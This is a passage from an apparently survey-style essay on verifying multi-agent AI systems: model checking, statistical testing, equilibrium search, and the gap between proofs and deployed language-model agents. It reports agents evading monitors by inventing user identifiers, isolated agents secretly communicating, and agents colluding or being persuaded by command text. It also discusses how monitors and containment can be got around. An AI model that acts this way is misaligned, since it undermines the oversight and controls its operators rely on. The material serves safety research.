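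They therefore also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Trees | Networks, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| a collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| a drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| the drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| the drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
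| the drones capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
| the drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |

The difference between the trees and the networks is larger than the margin in all six rows, though only just for collisions. Farooq and Iqbal nevertheless describe the differences in the safety properties as lying within the confidence intervals. The trees do slightly worse than the networks every time, so the errors are on the safe side, but the method does not ensure this.

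The simulation is also the best evidence about the networks. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes show that the collision probability is well below 1%, and this does not depend on the trees. The trees are still useful to an auditor, who can read the branches that lead to collisions or repeat the check for other starting positions.

The results also depend on the type of message the drones exchange. The main policies send one of 128 fixed messages, while two other kinds of policy send lists of real numbers. For these two, the trees matched only about 85% of the networks' decisions and satisfied 13 or 14 properties. These policies completed the task almost as often as the main ones, so some of the additional property failures may come from the trees rather than the networks.

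### An error budget that exceeds the limit

To avoid modelling the whole fleet, Farooq and Iqbal calculate a collision probability for each pair of drones and add the results. The sum is a valid upper bound on the probability of any collision in the fleet if the pairwise probabilities are correct. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the sum is 0.41%.

However, the figures for the pairs are estimates. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the errors for 21 pairs could add up to 21 · 0.08 = 1.68 points. The total could then be as high as 0.41 + 1.68 = 2.09%, although they write that it would still be well below the limit of 1%. Even for five drones, with ten pairs, the total could reach 0.3 + 10 · 0.08 = 1.1%.

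The drones may still be safe. A simulation of seven drones gave a collision probability of 0.38%. The allowance of 0.08 points is nearly twice the highest estimated probability for any pair, so the true errors may be much smaller. But the allowance is only the change that the team saw when they halved the data for the estimates, so the errors could also exceed it. Farooq and Iqbal say that they do not claim provably conservative bounds.

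The estimates also depend on how the other drones behave. When the method checks one pair, it represents all other drones by random processes fitted to 1,000 recorded episodes. The result therefore describes a fleet in which every drone behaves as it did in those episodes. The study doesn't examine what a drone could do if someone retrained or took control of it, so it doesn't establish coalition safety, even for a coalition containing only one drone.

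One could use the trees for such a check by building only the outsiders' trees into the model and computing the highest probability of a collision that a coalition can cause. The result would still need a bound on how much the trees differ from the networks.

To make the bounds conservative, Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and calculating the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The 0.8% figure is probably too low, because they assume intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, and a typical situation in their data has only 87 observations. With that many observations, the standard 99% interval for an action that never occurred runs from 0 to 1 − 0.005^(1/87) ≈ 0.06, and the intervals for other actions are wider. Each interval also has up to a 1% chance of missing the true value. Their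 data cover 44 situations, so with one interval for each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 44%.

### Games in which nature picks the probabilities

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends PRISM-games to models with intervals in place of exact probabilities. An imaginary player called nature picks the probabilities within the intervals. In a zero-sum game, nature picks them to help the coalition's opponent, so the result is what the coalition can guarantee in the worst case.

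In the runner game, suppose that a guard who guesses right captures the runner with a probability c between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of exactly ½. The runner still does best to toss a fair coin, so the value satisfies

v = ½ + ½ · (1 − c) · v, so v = 1/(1 + c)

The value is 0.625 for c = 0.6 and about 0.714 for c = 0.4. The safe figure to report is 0.625 if the runner is a rescue robot and about 0.714 if it is an attacker, in which case nature must be modeled as choosing c in the runner's favor.

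The algorithm adds one step to value iteration. Before it solves the matrix game in a state, it finds nature's worst choice for each joint action. Suppose a joint action can lead to states with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, whose probabilities lie in the intervals 0.2–0.4, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Nature starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.7. It then gives as much as possible of the remaining 0.3 to the worst state, which reaches its limit of 0.4, and the last 0.1 to the middle state. The expected value is

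0.2 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.42

Small uncertainties can add up over time. When two robots cross a 12×12 grid and robot 2 is hostile, robot 1 can guarantee a safe arrival within 12 steps with probability 0.52. If every uncertain probability in the model may be off by 0.01, that probability falls to 0.42.

### Why a robust equilibrium may not exist

When each player has its own goal, the paper's solution concept is a robust equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium for all probabilities within the intervals. A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every game with probabilities in those intervals has a Nash equilibrium.

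Suppose a player chooses between two routes that lead to its goal with probabilities p and q, both between 0.4 and 0.6. For any exact values, the best choice is the route with the higher probability. But no single strategy is best for all values in this range, because only the first route is best if p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and only the second is best if p = 0.4 and q = 0.6.

Randomising does not remove the incentive to deviate. If the player chooses a route by tossing a fair coin, it succeeds with probability 0.5, but with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 it could gain 0.1 by always taking the first route. With a biased coin, the largest possible gain is higher. The game therefore has a robust equilibrium only if we ignore gains of up to 0.1.

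As with A-Nash, a claim about all robust equilibria is vacuously true if none exist. None existed in one of the paper's benchmarks, where two robots each minimise an expected total on the way to their goals.

To find robust equilibria, the algorithm lets nature minimise the sum of the players' payoffs and computes the equilibria of the resulting game. It then discards every candidate from which a player could gain by deviating under some probabilities within the intervals. This last step is expensive. The table compares running times on a machine with 16 GB of memory:

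| Type of check | Model | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-sum | robots on a 12×12 grid | 20,450 | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
| zero-sum | ALOHA | 2,237,981 | 78 minutes | 71 minutes |
| equilibrium | robots on a 12×12 grid | 20,450 | 9 seconds | 48 minutes |
| equilibrium | ALOHA with a deadline | 413,035 | 4 seconds | 55 minutes |

The zero-sum checks took at most about twice as long with intervals, and were slightly faster in the larger ALOHA model because value iteration needed fewer updates. The equilibrium checks in the table took more than 300 times as long with intervals. The tool handles only two players or two coalitions.

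In zero-sum checks, if all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, the real coalition can guarantee at least the computed value, apart from numerical error. If the intervals come from data and are all correct together with 95% confidence, this guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. The benchmark intervals, however, extend 0.01 or 1/257 in each direction from known probabilities and do not come from data.

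Real data would raise a further difficulty, because the method requires the lower limit on every possible transition's probability to be above 0. This ensures that all games within the intervals have the same transitions. But if an event never occurs in the data, its confidence interval starts at 0, and the modeller must either declare the event impossible or assume a minimum probability that the data do not support. Intervals also do not account for states missing from the model, such as the operator's reset in the approval game.

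### Confidence from repeated runs

Sampling needs no model, so it can be used when a game's transition probabilities are unknown. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train agents in such games, with temporal formulas as their goals. Each agent receives a reward at the end of an episode that depends on whether its formula was true. After training, they freeze all policies and run new episodes to estimate how often each agent achieves its goal.

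Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of successes in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. Solving for t with n = 1,000 gives

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 1,000)) = √(3.689/2,000) ≈ 0.043

After 1,000 runs, the true probability lies within 0.043 of the observed share with at least 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network, so it is the same for a lookup table and a large language model. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

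Suppose an agent must succeed with probability at least 0.8. The sample certifies this if the whole interval is at or above 0.8 and refutes it if the whole interval is below 0.8. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

One of the team's eight test games is Commons Harvest, in which four agents collect apples and can zap one another. The first agent's goal is to collect an apple and never be zapped, with a required probability of 0.8. Its average success rate was 0.817, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.860. The result is inconclusive because the interval contains 0.8. If the true probability were 0.817, reducing the margin to 0.017 would take about 6,400 runs.

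Even with more runs, the average would not be a certificate, because a certificate must refer to one particular set of frozen policies and the average covers five separately trained groups of agents. When Adalat and colleagues tested the groups individually, three met the requirement for the first agent and two did not. The average also does not show how unequal the agents were, since the third and fourth agents achieved their goals in less than 1% of runs.

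The same runs can be used to test several claims if the claims are chosen in advance. For 95% confidence in four claims at once, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/4, which widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.050. The margin grows slowly: even 166 million claims, one for each coalition of three among 1,000 agents, would widen it only to about 0.106. But these claims would cover only what each coalition does under its current policies, and estimating what it could do would require new runs for every alternative strategy.

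Agents with memory can respond differently to the same observation depending on what happened earlier. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) fixes an observation and estimates the share of possible memory states in which the agent would choose an undesired action. A classifier trained on the policy's histories determines which memory states are possible, so the estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. The share can also differ from how often the agent takes undesired actions, since some memory states occur much more often than others.

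When there are several agents, the method checks each separately and reports the worst result. If five agents each misbehave with probability 1%, it reports 1%, although the probability that at least one misbehaves could be as high as 5%. It would also miss harm that requires several agents. In the approval game, a single approval is harmless, so no agent's action is undesired by itself. Like most of the probabilistic methods in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, it checks a single decision rather than a whole run.

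### Searching for better responses

Sampling can also help test whether trained agents are in equilibrium. Exploitability is the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. If exploitability is at most 0.05, the policies form an equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05, the standard that Adalat and colleagues aim for.

The method estimates each agent's possible gain by freezing the other agents, training that agent further, and measuring how much its success rate improves. It then adds up the gains. The sum is a cautious measure because it can exceed the tolerance even when no single gain does, as when two gains of 0.03 add up to 0.06.

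Exploitability is a maximum over all possible strategies, but further training tries only a few, so failing to find a better strategy does not rule one out. If training does find a gain larger than the tolerance, and enough new runs confirm it, the policies are not an equilibrium within that tolerance.

The search was especially short in Commons Harvest, where each agent trained for 1,536 more steps, about one and a half episodes, after about 200,000 steps of original training. The reported gains added up to 0.206, but each comparison used only 32 episodes. With four agents, the margin of error for each gain is then about 0.56, more than ten times the tolerance. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 4,060 episodes per comparison. Adalat and colleagues state that low scores do not establish an equilibrium.

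In another of their games, the search missed a possible gain. A guard tries to catch an intruder, who tries to avoid contact. After training, the guard caught the intruder in almost none of the test runs, and the search found a possible gain of 0.000. But the team also calculated the value of the game and found that the guard can guarantee a probability of about 0.13 of catching any intruder. The guard could therefore have gained about 0.13, well above the tolerance.

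The same asymmetry applies to coalition safety. One can freeze the outsiders' policies and train a coalition to cause harm. If the coalition succeeds, the outsiders' policies do not prevent harm, but if it fails, a better-trained coalition might still succeed. A guarantee requires the exact maximum over the coalition's strategies, which model checkers can compute only for small models.

### Rare failures and further learning

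A safety requirement may allow only one failure in a million runs. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for such small probabilities and would require about 1.5 trillion runs. A direct calculation gives a much better result. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, this probability must be at most 0.05:

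(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

If one failure occurs, the number of runs needed rises to about 4.7 million. Three million runs may be feasible in a fast simulator, but with real drones and 200 one-second steps per run, they would take 19 years of flight time. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a widely used system, since a system that runs a million times a day would fail about once a day.

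Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests a version that fails slightly too often, sees it rejected, changes it a little and tests again. Each unsafe version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer has to divide that 5% among all planned tests, which makes each test longer.

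All these bounds assume frozen policies. If an agent learns from new experience after the test, the old runs came from a different system. The most one can say is that

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + probability that a run contains a changed decision

If an update to one agent changes a decision in one run out of 1,000, a bound of one in a million rises to about one in 1,000. The update can also put the other agents in situations that never came up in the test, even if their own policies stay the same. Keeping the original bound would therefore require another three million runs after every update to any agent.

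## From a proof about a model to a claim about deployed agents

Model checking ends with a statement about a model. Anyone who concludes from "the model satisfies the formula" that the deployed agents are safe also relies on five premises:

1. The model contains every relevant action and every channel through which the agents can communicate.
2. The formula means what the people who asked for it meant.
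3. The agents' policies stay as they are in the model.
4. The solver's answer is correct.
5. The conditions of deployment match those in the model.

An engineer can defend all five for a warehouse robot with four moves and a small frozen network. They are much harder to defend for language-model agents, which act by writing text of any length and whose behaviour depends on context that the modeller may never see. The provider can also replace the underlying model at any time, and the agents' tools can change the environment. Suppose all four agents in the approval game are language models on a company's computer system.

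### Actions and channels that the model leaves out

In the model, *a*, *b* and *c* can only approve or wait. With access to a command line, *a* could also edit the file that sets how many approvals a command needs, or leave notes for *b* in a log. Nobody can list everything that a command line allows. Communication channels between agents are just as hard to rule out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

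Omitting an action from the model is a more serious error than omitting a communication channel. The full-information reading of ATL already lets a coalition act as if its members shared everything they observe, so a proof of inability can still hold when they exchange secret messages. But if *a* can lower the threshold to one approval and the model omits that action, the proof does not apply to the deployed system.

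One reply is to narrow the system being verified until the formal model covers all of it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) leave the language model unverified and prove a property of the agentic framework, the ordinary software that turns the language model's output into actions. Their proof treats the language model as a source of arbitrary actions from a fixed list of types. It shows that the framework lets through only the actions that a stated policy permits, whatever sequence it receives.

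They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework, with an interface of four types of action. The verified version lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. In the terms used for coalition safety, the framework is an outsider with a frozen policy, and the proof shows that it prevents the forbidden actions however capable or hostile the language model is.

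The proof assumes that the agents affect the outside world only through the verified interface. A bug in the operating system could break this assumption by opening another route. The interface also has to be narrow, because the guarantee is worth very little if one permitted action is "run any command".

A further problem arises when several agents each have their own verified framework, because their policies may together permit something that no single policy permits. For example, if one agent may read confidential files and another may upload files, the two could upload confidential files. Preventing this would require a policy that covers their combined actions. Moon and Varshney tested a file-reading agent and a document-retrieval system, so their experiments do not address this problem.

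### Formulas that mean something else

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, compiled 1,100 English requirements with translations into ATL or ATL\*. One of them is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." With two rovers, it could mean either of these:

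⟨⟨r₁⟩⟩G ¬*hazard₁* ∧ ⟨⟨r₂⟩⟩G ¬*hazard₂*
⟨⟨r₁, r₂⟩⟩G ¬*hazard*

Here *hazard* is true if either rover is in a hazardous area. The first formula requires that each rover can stay safe by itself, and the second that they can stay safe together. If the first is true, so is the second, because the rovers can combine their strategies. But the second can be true when the first is false, for example if one rover can push the other into a pit. Someone who meant the first but checked the second could approve a fleet in which one faulty rover endangers the rest.

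On 218 test requirements, GPT-5.4 translated 85.6% correctly when given a few examples, and a fine-tuned open-weight model with seven billion parameters translated 84.4%. These figures are estimates, because another language model graded most translations that did not match the reference exactly. Its grades matched those of human experts on 82% of the cases they audited.

A safety claim may need many formulas. If errors were independent and each translation had an 85.6% chance of being correct, ten translations would all be correct with probability 0.856¹⁰ ≈ 0.21. A formula that is too strict often fails, and the counterexample shows the mistake, but one that is too weak can pass without any warning. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

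One advantage of formal specifications is that a formula, unlike a network's weights, is short enough for experts to review. Experts can also test whether the formula rejects a deliberately broken system. Moon and Varshney automated such tests for specifications written by language models. One specification passed every test even though part of it was vacuous. That part restricted the contents of a record that the modelled system never wrote to, so it was true whatever the agent did. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that such records can be non-empty.

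Review does not help if nobody can write the requirement as a formula about actions and states. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception for this reason, since both depend on what a text means.

### Policies that change

A language model with frozen weights is a frozen policy only if the state includes everything in its context. Suppose a model checker queries the supervisor *s* in the state *armed*, and *s* freezes the system. In deployment, *s* also reads the text of the command, which might include "the security team has already approved this test". The state *armed* covers all such texts, but the model checker tried only one. If the provider updates the model, *s* may respond differently even to the same text, and earlier test runs no longer support the same bound on the failure rate.

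Designers can get around this by relying on as few policies as possible. A proof that the outsiders' policies prevent harm still holds after any update to the coalition's members, so designers can choose outsiders whose behaviour is easy to keep fixed. A ten-line program that freezes every armed command is unaffected by persuasive text and changes only when somebody edits it, but it also blocks every legitimate command. Telling harmful commands from useful ones may require a language model, which would bring back the problem of hidden context.

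### Errors in the solver

Model checkers and constraint solvers can give wrong results even about the model. Value iteration can stop too early, and rounding errors can invalidate a result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find cases where two neural-network verifiers gave wrong results.

This is probably the easiest premise to secure. For example, if a tool outputs an invariant, a much simpler program can check it. Some trust always remains, though. Moon and Varshney rely on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so they have to trust its verifier and compiler, but not the language model.

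### Deployment that differs from the model

A correct proof about a neural network usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ can give 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and then behave differently. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

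Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding error has a known limit. Their attack requires a malicious designer, so it matters most to someone verifying a network supplied by another party.

Tools can cause a larger mismatch, because an agent that grants permissions or starts new agents changes the game's actions and players, while the proof still describes the original game. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

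*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) had argued a few months earlier that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. This is convincing for some specifications. For example, proving that an agent never pays an unlisted account requires a model of the payment system, not of the economy. But proving that it never helps cause an epidemic would require a model of much of biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demands of one biological proposal to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

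### What works for several language-model agents

The 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues gives an idea of what verifiers can do with language-model agents today:

| Method | What the result covers | Reported scale or speed |
|---|---|---|
| model checking of plans | every step of a finished plan | 5 to 30 actions |
| static checks of workflows | every path through a graph fixed in advance | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
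| run-time monitoring | the next action or a short sequence | milliseconds per rule |
| ATL model checking | what coalitions can force | none of the 38 studies |

Software-engineering tasks can take more than 100 actions, and most deployed agents choose their actions as they go instead of following a fixed graph. The checks can still find real problems. In one study, 55% of 18 workflows violated a rule about human approval.

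Only two of the 38 studies verify systems of several agents, and both turn the system into a single automaton. One checks how language models assign tasks to robots in a factory. The other represents the language model as a component of a finite-state machine that may choose any available option. Neither uses ATL or an equilibrium concept, so they do not establish which outcomes a group of agents could force.

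Of the strategic problems that Dantas and colleagues list, only ATL verification with full information takes time polynomial in the size of the full transition table. They note that full information is unrealistic for agents that cannot observe each other's reasoning, and that the problem is undecidable with limited information and perfect recall. They suggest the more manageable task of verifying the protocols through which agents communicate, for example to show that the agents cannot deadlock or gain extra privileges.

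### Verifying the protocol and checking messages

A protocol specifies who may send which type of message and when. It can be finite even if the agents are not, so a model checker can examine every sequence of messages it permits. A monitor then checks each message before delivery and rejects any that the protocol does not allow, which enforces some of the conditions that the proof assumes. In the approval game, a short program could accept only "approve" or "wait" from *a*, *b* and *c*, and count the approvals itself.

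Blocking bad actions does not guarantee that agents complete their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get past the checks. Nobody has replicated these figures. Another system also steers the model towards a permitted action when it blocks a forbidden one. This raised GPT-5's rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. But the reported results don't include how many tasks GPT-5 completed both safely and correctly, so it is unclear whether steering solves the problem.

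*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) tested message checking on negotiations in which two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and agent 2 valued A at 1 and B at 2. Giving all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2 yields the highest total value, 400. An even split yields 300, an efficiency of 0.75.

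The agents either talked freely, used a fixed message format, or used the format with a program that returned invalid messages to the sender. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each condition 30 times with each of two Llama models, always using the same model for both agents. Efficiency in the table is the average over negotiations that reached agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Condition | Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Efficiency | Agreement, Llama 4 Scout | Efficiency |
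|---|---|---|---|---|
| free conversation | 90% | 0.753 (0.102) | 93% | 0.761 (0.093) |
| fixed format | 100% | 0.758 (0.152) | 100% | 0.835 (0.066) |
| fixed format with checks | 100% | 0.782 (0.083) | 100% | 0.828 (0.058) |

The table overstates how much the fixed format helped with reaching agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations counted as failures for the smaller model and found that two had ended in agreement, which raises its agreement rate to about 97%.

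They conclude that checking makes results more consistent for both models. The evidence is good for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell by almost half. For the larger one, the drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance in 30 runs. A message can also follow the protocol and still propose a poor deal, and checking had little effect on average efficiency, which stayed closer to an even split than to the best trade.

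In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao report that a flaw in their code made the planned comparison meaningless.

### What a monitor of single runs misses

The same study included an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal there whatever the others do. The bidder who valued the item most, at 90, won it in all 30 runs with each model. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid exactly 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

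A monitor that checked only who won would have found no difference between the models. The next-highest value was 65, so the inaccurate bids did no harm. But against a rival that bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 and given up a profit of 10. Even a monitor that recorded all the bids could not identify the untruthful ones without knowing the bidders' private values. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change its incentives without any sign in the protocol.

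A single run also cannot establish that an agent has an ability. The formula ⟨⟨*s*⟩⟩G ¬*executed* concerns every response the others might make, but a run contains only one. If no command is executed for a year, the reason may be that *s* can stop every command, or that *a* and *b* never tried to get one executed.

Equilibrium has the same problem, because it depends on what an agent would have earned by acting differently, given how the others would have reacted. If two sellers keep prices high by threatening a price war, the threat may never show up in the record. Testing for it requires an intervention, like the forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments.

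Permitted messages can carry hidden content. If the protocol includes a free-text field, agents can use it to manipulate or collude while sending only valid messages. Reading the agents' reasoning may reveal some of this behavior, but pricing agents that described their market accurately still charged high prices.

### Are proofs about restricted interfaces worth having?

Moon and Varshney argue that a proof that an agent's framework matches its specification does not depend on the character of the AI. Alignment training and monitoring of a model's reasoning rest on assumptions that become harder to verify as models grow more capable, but whether a framework matches its specification does not depend on the model's capability. Many of the actions people fear most, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server or making irreversible payments, have to pass through an interface.

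Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He wants to extract the algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. The code could then replace the network, which would remove much of the uncertainty about its policy. His example is a network that learned to add numbers, which is far simpler than a language model. He would also make artificial general intelligence illegal unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds.

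Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but calls it "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He also thinks building only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tension for robots, where the complexity that makes learned policies useful also limits how confident anyone can be in them.

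The two sides disagree mainly about how much safety restricted interfaces provide, which depends on how much of the possible harm comes from actions that a program can recognise. If an agent can only pay listed suppliers up to a daily limit, a proof about the interface covers most of the financial risk. But much of the risk from a general assistant lies in what its text leads people to do. For example, it could persuade an employee to add an account to the list of suppliers, and every action that passed through the verified interface would still comply with the policy.
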